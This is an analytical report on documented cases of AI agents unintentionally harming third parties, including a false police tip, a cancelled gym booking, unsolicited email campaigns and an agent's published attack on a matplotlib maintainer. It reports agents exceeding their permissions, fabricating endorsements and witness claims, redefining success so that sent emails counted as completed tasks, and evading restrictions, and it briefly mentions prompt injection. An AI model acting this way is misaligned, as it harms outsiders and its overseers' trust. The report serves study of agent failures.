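# Unintended Harm to Third Parties by Deployed AI Agents: The Documented Cases and What They Have in Common

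## What counts as harm to a third party by an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents send messages, fill in forms, place orders and query other people's computers, and these actions sometimes harm someone who neither ran the agent nor agreed to deal with it. On July 18, 2026, the AI company Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page, the agent filled in a form for tips about unsolved murders and falsely indicated that it might have information on a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police.

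Anthropic had not wanted anyone to receive a false tip, and the police had never agreed to take part in the exercise. Other cases are harder to classify, partly because writers mean different things by "user" and "harm".

### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, carries out actions such as clicking.

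When an agent fills in a web form, the scaffolding gives the model its goal, the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the contents of the page open in the browser. The model returns a line in a fixed format, for example one that names a box on the form and the words to put in it. The scaffolding types those words into the box, captures the changed page and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete, or the time or money runs out.

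*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the agent's part in this cycle into observing, understanding, deciding and acting, each of which can go wrong separately. In one of its examples, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding didn't show it all of the error messages. The model's choice could be reasonable given the information it had, and the result would still be bad.

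A tool is anything that lets the model act, such as a browser, an email account, a payment method or a command line. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), a product announcement from the maker of the Grok models, lists what a company gives a shared workplace agent: files and instructions, plugins for applications such as Salesforce and GitHub, credentials for services that have no plugin, and a memory. The plugins and credentials supply much of the agent's access, meaning what it is technically able to do. Access is different from permission, which is what the operator and the owner of the affected site or account have allowed the agent to do. The cycle described above has no step for asking a website's owner for permission, and a form that accepts text from anyone also accepts it from an agent.

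### Developer, operator, user and third party

A third party is anyone an agent affects other than its developer, operator or user. The developer is the company that trained the model or built the agent product. The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its goal and access. The user is the person the agent acts for, who may also be the operator.

ZURB's *Claude agent hacked a gym's booking API to move its owner up* describes how Andrew Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list at his gym, asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent was OpenClaw, a free program, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found the interface through which the gym's booking system takes requests. The interface did not check whether members were cancelling their own reservations, and the agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. Bird told it to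 undo the cancellation, but it could not, because the booking system blocked attempts to restore another member's record.

| Party | Who it was | What the cancellation meant for them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, which trained the model, and the makers of OpenClaw | A headline that tied Claude to a hack |
| Operator | Bird, who set the agent running | A cancellation he had not asked for and could not reverse |
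| User | Bird again, since the agent was acting for him | One fewer person ahead of him |
| Third party | The member in first place, and the gym | The member lost a place; the gym lost control of its own list |

The agent could access other members' bookings but had no permission to change them. The gym still counts as a third party, even though its poor security helped cause the problem.

Bird filled two of the roles himself, which is common with OpenClaw. The software is open source, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it at home (The Star, *AI agents they're fun they're useful but don't give them the credit*, 2026). When a business runs a system for its customers, different parties fill the roles. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of an insurance company whose customer-service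 chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer (here, the operator) and the insurer's customers are the users.

An insurer's customer can be either a user or a third party. A customer who chats with the insurer's bot is a user. If the insurer's engineers run a coding agent on a database and it deletes a customer's policy records, that customer is a third party, because they never dealt with an agent. These labels do not determine who legally owes compensation.

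### Four tests

An event counts as unintended harm to a third party by an AI agent if it passes four tests:

1. An agent took an action.
2. The action had an effect outside the operator's own affairs.
3. Nobody intended the harm.
4. A source documents it.

Requiring an action by the agent excludes harms that merely occur at a company that uses AI. If a manager misjudges an agent's summary and cancels a supplier's contract, the supplier's loss does not count, because the manager took the action. Hoffmann sets a similar condition. She traces the "chain of harm", the series of events between deployment and damage, and counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage.

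Many of the best-known agent mishaps do not count as third-party harm because they harmed the agent's own user. A Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 on the columnist's credit card without approval; the column is in the AI Incident Database as *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her email. Yue later explained that her real inbox was so much bigger than the dummy one she had tested that the agent lost her original instruction, according to *AI agents behaving badly real world cautionary tales* from ICAEW, the accountants' institute. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that changed so much on its user's computer that it became unusable. These users suffered real losses, but they had chosen to run an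 agent, decided what it could reach and could switch it off. An outsider can do none of these things and usually cannot even tell that an agent is involved.

Intent matters because intentional and unintentional harms need different remedies. Hoffmann sorts harm into six mechanisms. The three intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended consequence of deploying a system in a particular setting. She points out that better security may stop an attacker but does nothing about integration harm.

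Intent is also the hardest of the four to judge. Hoffmann describes it as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard somewhere in the middle. Bird's case falls in that middle range. Moving up a waiting list means displacing people ahead, so in a sense he asked for someone else to lose out. But he did not ask the agent to cancel a stranger's booking, and he tried to reverse the cancellation. Hoffmann treats unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That seems the right default here too, since outsiders rarely know what a developer or operator foresaw.

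One reason to require a source is to keep out rumours. A screenshot of an agent misbehaving is easy to fake and hard to check, and the developer or operator usually holds the logs that would show what happened. Sources also vary in strength. Both sides confirmed the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7 (telling the affected party that an AI agent caused the event is called notice), as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and the police then found the entry in their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, which makes its cases harder to check, but a company has little reason to invent misconduct by its own product. The gym story has weaker sources,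 namely ZURB's retelling and trade press such as TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was*, so it is more useful as an illustration than as proof.

### Cases at the boundary

Annika Benning had returned a swimsuit and wanted help choosing a replacement. Her agent skipped the usual confirmation step, placed an order and paid for it with the refund money, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a round-up on a Ukrainian technology site. The problem was that she had not approved any purchase. This does not count as harm to a third party because the agent was acting for her, the money was hers and, as far as the account goes, the shop made an ordinary sale. It would count if there were evidence that the shop had lost something. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) describes how that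 could happen. A man whose agent buys an unwanted blazer from the Gap will probably complain to the Gap and expect his money back.

A chatbot that tells a traveller the wrong refund policy also does not count as causing third-party harm, because it took no action beyond answering and the traveller was its user. If the same system cancelled the wrong passenger's booking, that would count. Text can also be an action when an agent uses a tool to show it to people who did not ask for it, as with an email to a stranger or a public post about a named person.

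This line is not always clear. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready for real* describes a fire alarm at the software company JetBrains. An employee mentioned the alarm on Slack, the workplace chat service, and an AI assistant in the channel replied with reassurance. Bad advice in a fire could kill someone, and one could call the message an action because it was posted in a channel full of people. The case still does not meet the requirement of an effect on outsiders, because the assistant was talking to staff in their own company's workspace.

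This report excludes cases in which an attacker controlled the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a webpage or email that the agent will read. Ezell and colleagues describe testers who sent an email with hidden instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot and got it to give up sensitive information without the user's knowledge. They include prompt injection among the causes of agent incidents because they want to know what failed inside the system. Hoffmann, who wants to know whose behaviour has to change, classes attacks as intentional harm. Hoffmann's division is more useful here because this report is about what agents do to outsiders when everyone involved means well. The report includes the case of Bird's agent, which "hacked" the gym according to ZURB's headline, because no attacker was steering it.

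This report includes safety tests that reach real websites. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The evaluators intended the models to attack only a made-up target, so the break-ins were unintended, and the owners of the real systems were no less affected because the attack was thought to be an exercise.

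Read literally, the tests include driverless cars. A driverless car pursues a goal through a series of actions, it can injure people who aren't riding in it, nobody intends the crash, and the police record it. This report excludes them as a choice of scope, because it covers agents that act through software other people also use, such as inboxes, order forms and servers. Those agents' failures tend to involve access and permission rather than perception and braking, and road-safety agencies already have their own ways of counting crashes. Leaving cars out is a limitation, since Hoffmann finds that many AI harms involve single-purpose systems and that the risk of harm is only weakly related to model capability.

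### Where the agent was running

The same act can mean different things depending on who was running the agent and why. Four labels cover the settings:

- Public product: an agent that members of the public can obtain, doing a job its operator actually wanted done. Bird's OpenClaw and the egg-buying Operator both belong here.
- Public experiment: people turn an agent loose in the real world to see what happens and to tell others about it. In an experiment that Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes, an OpenClaw agent named Cass had the job of reporting a pothole in Greenwich. It emailed the council and contacted a member of parliament, using one experimenter's real name without permission.
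- Use inside an AI company: the developer's own staff put agents to work. SpaceXSI, for instance, has Team Bots brief its account teams each morning and coordinate engineering projects.
- Live-internet test: an evaluation or experiment in which the agent could reach real websites and people, by design or by mistake.

Some cases fit two labels. Anthropic ran the agent that sent the Philadelphia tip, but the agent was doing made-up tasks on real webpages and nobody needed the results for their work, so "live-internet test" describes the case better.

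The labels matter most when generalising from a case. In the hacking evaluations, Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, though the models kept their safety training. A break-in under those conditions is still a real break-in for the affected company, but it is poor evidence of how often a paying customer's agent would do the same.

### Incidents, hazards and the interests at stake

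An incident is an event in which harm occurred, while a hazard is one in which harm could have occurred but didn't. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, similarly defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. When Microsoft's agents fell for scams in a simulated marketplace, the OECD's monitor classed the result as a hazard because no harm had occurred (OECD, *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, 2025). The gym's unguarded booking interface was a hazard for as long as it existed, and it became part of an incident when an agent used it.

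The Philadelphia tip is a borderline case. Anthropic says that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact, and this one fits that description. It counts as a very small incident because a false statement entered a police department's records and the department had to search for it. The larger harm, a detective following a false lead or a family hearing of one, remained a hazard.

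What counts as harm at all is a further question. The OECD's definition of an incident, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights and of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A lost place in a gym queue fits none of these comfortably. Much of what agents have done to outsiders is on that scale, so it helps to ask which interest of the third party the agent damaged:

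- Attention: the time people spend reading, answering or sorting what an agent sends them. The Greenwich council officer who opened Cass's email spent a little of it.
- Reputation: what others believe about a person or organisation.
- Control of one's business: deciding whom to deal with, on what terms and at what price. An agent that gets around a fee to reach data, as happened in one group of Anthropic's cases, takes some of this away.
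- Security of systems: keeping unauthorised parties out, whether or not they break anything. Another group of Anthropic's cases involved Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Continuity of a service: the service keeps running for the people who rely on it.

A single act can damage several of these. Bird's agent got past the security of the gym's booking system and overrode the gym's control of its own waiting list. A member lost a place as a result, and may well have written to the gym to ask why, which would have taken up somebody's attention.

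## Unwanted messages

An unwanted message from an AI agent takes time and attention from someone who never agreed to hear from it. The recipient has to work out who or what sent the message and decide whether to answer. If the content is false, the recipient may believe it or spend longer checking it. False content can also misrepresent an organisation that never saw the message.

In most of the cases below, a person gave an agent a goal or a new tool, and the agent wrote to strangers without a person choosing the recipients or reading the messages first. These messages take as much of the recipients' time as ordinary spam. But an operator who never meant to bother anyone may well stop when people complain, whereas a spammer, who sends messages deliberately, won't.

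### The AI Village

The best-documented case is the AI Village, a public experiment that the American nonprofit Sage runs through its project AI Digest. Its operators publish the agents' logs. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the team set 16 goals for 19 models between April and December 2025, and about ten agents were running at once by the end of the year. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and all the agents shared a group chat.

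Adam Binksmith, one of the AI Village's creators, describes its routine in *How the AI Village works*. He or a colleague posts a goal in the chat, usually on a Monday, and then sends perhaps one to four more messages that week. About every 40 actions, an agent writes notes on what it needs to remember and starts a fresh session with them. The team rarely intervenes because it wants to see what agents do when left alone. In 2025 nobody checked the agents' emails before they went out.

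In the autumn the team asked the agents first to reduce global poverty and then to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. For the first goal, the agents built a web page that tells people which benefits they may qualify for. For the second, they built a copy of a New York Times word game. They then promoted both by email. According to an AI-written summary from AI Digest, the campaign for the game alone included more than 120 emails.

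Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions, and most went to addresses the agents had made up, so only a few dozen reached a person. An earlier version of the article gave the number of emails sent as about 300. That figure still circulates, but it overstates the number of people affected by perhaps a factor of ten. Tekofsky gives no separate error rate for the emails that arrived.

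The errors grew as the agents repeated them. Heifer International was the only charity that answered the poverty emails, and its representatives turned down two of the agents separately. One of the two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and it called this social proof. Over tens of emails, the agents turned this into a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Claude Opus 4.1 made that claim even though the rejection was in its own notes. Another email told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when another agent had done so.

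The emails about the game also drifted from the facts, typically after five to ten messages, though no misread reply had caused it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials from teachers who did not exist.

The recipients of these emails lost some time and might have adopted a tool because of a false endorsement. The agents also harmed Heifer by using its name to vouch for something it had twice refused. However, Tekofsky found that all seven emails sent by Gemini 2.5 Pro were truthful.

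### From a kindness goal to Rob Pike's inbox

On December 22, 2025, Binksmith gave ten agents a new goal for the holiday week: to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. The full message is in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

The agents decided to send thank-you emails, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to people who maintain free software. It sent 11 emails on the first day, while Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. Haiku sent 31 the next day. Under a procedure the agents devised and named "Law M", an agent checked after each email for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the email in the Sent folder. This confirmed only that the email had gone out, but the agents recorded it as a completed act and no longer required that the recipient appreciate it. By Christmas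 Day they had counted 157 acts and one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

These counts come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. At least one time in the summary looks wrong. In the summary, an agent finds a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, at 18:10 on December 25, but the logs show that Opus emailed him at 18:28 that day.

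For the email to Rob Pike there is better evidence. Pike is a software engineer who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, downloaded the Village's records for that day and extracted the entries about him. All times are UTC on December 25:

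- 18:37:38: Opus reported that it had found Pike's address and typed it into a new email. It had used a trick that works on GitHub, the site where programmers share code: adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals its author's email address. The session then ended.
- 18:39:29: Opus had typed the subject line, and the session ended again.
- 18:42:26: It had typed six paragraphs of thanks but had not pressed Send.
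- 18:43:34: It had sent the email and seen the count in its Sent folder rise from 58 to 59. It declared the act complete and began looking for the next recipient, with Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, among the candidates.

Pike was the third recipient of the day, after Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft and van Rossum, and the three emails went out about 15 minutes apart. In November, most of the intended recipients got no email because the addresses were made up. In December, Opus took addresses from real code changes, so its emails were much more likely to arrive. It is unknown how many of the 157 emails were delivered, since a "Message sent" notice doesn't prove delivery, but Pike received his and posted it online.

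The email was polite and included a notice that it came from an AI system. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," Pike wrote in response, in a post that also attacked the AI industry's spending and environmental impact. Van Rossum replied to the agents with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, asked them to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness.

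The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", so some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. Willison called the signature a bad design choice.

### The operators' defence and what they changed

Binksmith replied publicly to Willison that the Village exists to find out how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which requires access to the real world. He said the team had not really considered the problem because the agents had not emailed many people until recently. He expected the time wasted to be "pretty minimal", but acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. He also conceded that the team should probably have acted earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* also quotes his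 defence that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

Willison accepted that the experiment was interesting but objected to wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought the fault was letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, and he holds that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He thought AI Digest's article on the autumn emails missed the point by treating the false claims as the main problem, since agents will obviously make mistakes.

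The Pike email supports Willison's rule, because nobody complained that the email was inaccurate. More truthful agents would have greatly improved the November emails but would not have helped Pike. The rule has a drawback for this kind of research, though, because a person who approves every email changes the behaviour under study.

On December 26 the team told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Within the hour it also ruled out comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, which some agents had started preparing instead. Later it added an approval tool. To contact a person, an agent must now submit the recipient and the text, and a human approves the request only if the message would provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents may still reply without approval to people who wrote first, and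 may contact AI systems outside the Village.

This comes close to what Willison asked for. It still relies on the agents following instructions, because after a refusal they are only told not to go ahead. Willison had noticed the same difficulty in December. He first thought the team should cut off the Gmail accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

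### An assistant with access to a contact list

Unlike the Village agents, which had to look for strangers to write to, a personal assistant has access to its owner's contacts. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw, the free agent program from the gym case, at the end of January 2026. At first it sent him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. It sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

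Boyd's wife and the contacts were third parties, but Boyd was not, because he was the agent's operator and user. "I realised it wasn't buggy," he told Bloomberg. "It was dangerous." The report relies on his account alone and doesn't include the number of contacts messaged or the reason the agent sent the messages.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, answered that the software was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. He blamed the main security breaches on users who had not read the guidelines. That may be a reasonable answer to a user like Boyd, but it doesn't apply to his phone contacts, because they had no guidelines to read.

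A smaller case shows that an ordinary change of settings can also lead to unwanted messages. In *My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend*, Michael Gu (2026) describes waking up to find that his agent had messaged his girlfriend on WhatsApp during the night. He had recently moved the agent from WhatsApp to Discord, another chat service, and he warns that others who make the same switch could run into the problem. An odd message to an employer or a former partner might be harder to explain than one to a girlfriend.

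### Agents that need money

On September 2, 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published the full text of two emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first came from an agent that called itself Tenner and described itself as an autonomous copy of Claude. It had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its operator's three rules barred it from borrowing the operator's identity, from forging documents or defeating identity checks, and from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. The rules did not limit whom it could contact.

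Tenner told Schneier that tests meant to screen out bots, sites that refuse traffic from data centres, and payment services too slow for its deadline had stopped it from earning before identity checks could. It had set up its own mail server, and the receiving servers had accepted six of its seven messages, though a server can accept an email and still file it as spam. The email to Schneier asked for nothing, so it is hard to see how it served the goal of making $5.25.

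The second email, apparently from a different agent, described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required a written application, eight had hidden or visible traps for bots in the form. This agent did not mention trying to make money.

Both agents identified themselves as AI, and Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent". Several of his readers found the first one interesting. Another reader asked whether an internet eccentric was posing as an autonomous agent. Schneier replied that this was possible, though both emails read like AI writing to him. No operator had come forward, so the emails are weaker evidence than the Village logs.

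Later that month, agents hosted by a commercial service, iLands, were sending the same kind of email. These agents can have their own email addresses, search the web and contact people. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), a writer reports getting half a dozen emails in two days from iLands agents offering to do his research. The agents needed income to buy more tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for running a model. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. The Russian security site SecurityLab, in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (2026), put the number of agents in the thousands.

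iLands is the closest of these cases to ordinary spam. Perhaps nobody at the company chose to write to Tedium. But if a company gives thousands of agents an email address and a need for income, emails to strangers are the obvious result. After the first complaints, it would be hard to call further emails unintended.

### Is a polite, accurate email a harm?

Some recipients welcome an agent's message. In February 2026, the philosopher Henry Shevlin got an email about a paper he had just published. It came from an agent that introduced itself in the second paragraph as a Claude model. He found the email sophisticated and wrote back, according to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*. Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, had built the agent in 306 lines of code and left it to decide what to do. The agent also emailed two researchers at AI companies, who did not answer.

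Even this friendly exchange wasted some effort. The agent could not read Shevlin's reply, perhaps because of a software error, and Yue took most of a month to come forward as the operator. After Shevlin posted about the email, more agents wrote to him.

A person who writes to a stranger spends time on the letter, which limits how many they send. An agent's operator spends a little money and may not know that the email exists. This difference weakens the argument that such an email isn't a harm because academics and others who publish an address have always received letters from strangers and can delete them in seconds. *When the Senders Are Machines* describes a considerate email that Jonas Kgomo received from an iLands agent. The agent said it was an AI, made a specific criticism of a publishing tool, offered to write a short memo on the subject and added that "no is a complete answer".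 Kgomo still didn't know whether a person had decided to contact him, or who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied.

The time wasted by unwanted emails depends heavily on how many agents send them. The table assumes that each email takes two minutes to open, read and dismiss, and is worth nothing to the recipient. The last row also assumes that 5,000 agents each send ten emails a day and that half of the emails arrive. Ten is a modest figure, since Opus sent 11 on the first day of the kindness goal.

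| Case | Emails that arrive | Recipients' time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Village outreach, autumn 2025, taking "a few dozen" as 36 | 36 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| The same outreach if every address had been real | 300 | 10 hours |
| Kindness goal, if all 157 acts were emails that arrived | 157 | 5 hours 14 minutes |
| 5,000 agents for one day | 25,000 | 833 hours |

On these assumptions, Binksmith was right that the kindness emails wasted little time. They took up less than one working day in total, spread over more than a hundred people. The 5,000 agents use up about 104 eight-hour working days every day. This result depends heavily on the two minutes assumed for each email. If recipients recognise the emails from the subject line and delete them in ten seconds, the loss falls to about 69 hours a day. If many of them reply, as Shevlin did, it rises well above 833 hours.

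The total also doesn't show how the emails are distributed among recipients. If the 25,000 emails in the last row each went to a different person, each recipient would lose two minutes, which hardly anyone would call a harm. If they all went to the same 1,000 people, each would get 25 a day and lose 50 minutes. Agents do not pick recipients at random. The Village agents wrote to famous programmers, and agents with questions about AI consciousness write to the few people who study it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, got a request for money to keep an agent running, according to Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*, and Kgomo reproduces another email to him from a self-described AI journalist.

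Each operator in this example takes only ten minutes a day from strangers and could honestly call that minimal. A single polite, accurate email does trivial harm at most, but that harm is a poor guide to what operators should allow, because recipients have to deal with the emails from all of them. The Village's later test, whether a message offers substantial value to its recipient, is a better standard than politeness or accuracy because it would prevent most of these emails from being sent.

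The time recipients lose is also an incomplete measure of the harm. Pike lost very few minutes, but he objected to a machine thanking him at all, so better wording would not have helped.

If nothing limits how many messages agents send, recipients have to sort them. Shevlin expects a flood of personalised emails from bots and says he may need an agent of his own to filter them. A strict filter will also discard some messages from people. Filters may also discourage bots from disclosing that they are AIs. Tenner complained to Schneier that websites blocked it just as they block bots that hide what they are, even though it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted.

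## False statements to the police and about a named person

False or damaging statements do a different kind of harm from unwanted email, which takes up its recipient's time even if the content is true. People may act on such a statement, as when a detective chooses which lead to follow or an employer looks up a job applicant. The person harmed is often not the reader and may never learn that the statement exists.

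If an agent reports a sighting that never happened, someone with the right records can show that the report is false. A hostile opinion is harder to refute. If an agent writes that a man rejected some code because he felt insecure, nobody can disprove it, and readers may mistake the opinion for a finding if it comes with enough detail. A true statement can also do harm if the agent chooses it to make someone look bad and leaves out the context. Fact-checking before publication would catch the invented sighting, but not the remark about insecurity or the true statement without its context.

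### The Philadelphia tip

The false murder tip that opened this report came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on random webpages, including a police page about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length, Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic had not told it to avoid forms.

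At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a short message that began, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page at around the time in question, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. It left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have replied.

News reports tend to repeat the tip's first sentence, which is vague enough to sound almost harmless. The second is worse because it is an invented witness statement. The page contained no description of a perpetrator that anyone could have matched. The only concrete detail was the street, which the model had taken from the page. A detective would have learned nothing from the tip, but might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

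No detective read the tip, because the website marked it as spam and did not forward it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) is accurate about where the tip went, but the police did not know they had it until Anthropic told them. The empty contact boxes may have made the message look like spam. If so, the rule against entering personal data happened to help stop the tip, and one with a made-up name and telephone number might have got through.

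Most of the rules deal with familiar risks of browser agents, such as spending money or opening accounts. Only the ban on destructive submissions could have covered the tip, and a false statement isn't obviously destructive. An employee with the same list would still have known not to lie to a homicide unit, because people don't treat a list of prohibitions as permission for everything else. Despite this gap in the rules, Anthropic puts the case in a category it describes as submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have".

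A rule against submitting forms would have been an obvious improvement, but it might not have been enough. In a separate case that Fortune mentions, an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

### Example text or a false report?

Anthropic thinks the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company added that further analysis might change its view of the cases in its report.

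A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. The model's job was to produce examples, and the message resembles the filler that a web designer types into a form to test it. With a different street name, it would fit almost any unsolved case. The model also had nothing to gain from a detective believing it. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning working around a restriction when the model can't complete a task, but nothing was blocking the model here.

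The police department objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person" who knew something about a homicide. It found no sign that anyone had breached its systems, but said this did not make the false tip less serious. It noted that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and urged technology companies to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. It also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

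Anthropic explained why the model wrote the message, while the police described how it would read to someone who received it, so the two accounts do not really contradict each other. Filler text is harmless in an unsubmitted form, but once an agent submits it to a police tip line, the reader cannot tell it from a real report. The police have the better argument about whether the tip was a harm, because the model's reasons would have made no difference to a detective who believed it.

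How to prevent false tips depends on why the model sends them. If the model didn't consider that somebody would read the form, clearer instructions or copies of webpages might solve most of the problem. If it would send a false tip even knowing that someone would read it, the fault is in the model and could appear in other tasks.

The model's written reasoning before it pressed Submit would be useful evidence, although such text doesn't always reflect what drives a model's choices. An experiment would be more useful. Researchers could put copies of the page on a private network and run the same task many times, telling the model in half of the runs that detectives read every tip. Anthropic's explanation would look right if the false tips stopped in those runs, while "example content" would be a poor description if they continued. One run on one page can't distinguish between these possibilities,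 so the evidence supports a claim about as strong as Anthropic's "appears".

### A rejected change to matplotlib

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, after he turned down code it had submitted. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, as did the gym agent and Chris Boyd's assistant.

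Shambaugh had found a way to make part of matplotlib slightly faster. He wrote it up as a task for someone else, with a description of the solution and measurements of the speedup. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, that this took longer than writing the code himself would have. The project labels such tasks "Good first issue" and keeps them for newcomers, who can learn to contribute on something small with the maintainers' help.

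On February 10 the agent took the task and submitted a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code that the maintainers can accept or close. The agent, whose GitHub account was called crabby-rathbun, proposed replacing one command for joining columns of numbers with a faster equivalent (crabby-rathbun, 2026). It described this as a narrower fix than the original proposal, limited to places where it had verified that the swap was safe.

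Shambaugh closed the request. The agent's website identified it as an AI agent, and the task was open only to human contributors, as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* also reports. Matplotlib's general policy is that a human must be involved in any new code contribution, because volunteers were struggling to review all the AI-generated code that people and agents were sending.

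The agent then researched Shambaugh and wrote an article about him. The article's web address contains the date February 11 and the title "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent replied to the closed request with a link to the article and a comment that, according to Willison (2026), accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

*Attacked by a Bot*, in the newsletter aithreatwatch, includes Shambaugh's description of the article. The agent had gone through his past contributions to matplotlib and used them to build a "hypocrisy" story, in which he worked on speed improvements himself but refused one from an AI. It also speculated about his motives and presented some invented details as fact. The newsletter wrongly calls matplotlib a database and describes the bot as posing as a human programmer, although Shambaugh had closed the request because the agent's website identified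 it as an AI.

The article contains all three kinds of statement. The invented details were false, and the claims about prejudice and insecurity were hostile opinions. The most effective statements may have been the true ones, that Shambaugh worked on performance and that he rejected the code because of who had submitted it. The agent left out that the task existed to teach beginners, and an agent that will never join the project gains nothing from the lesson.

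The agent soon published a second article apologising, admitting that it had crossed a line and promising to read projects' policies before contributing. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept working on GitHub. Such an apology does little for the person attacked, because readers who follow a link to the first article may never see the second.

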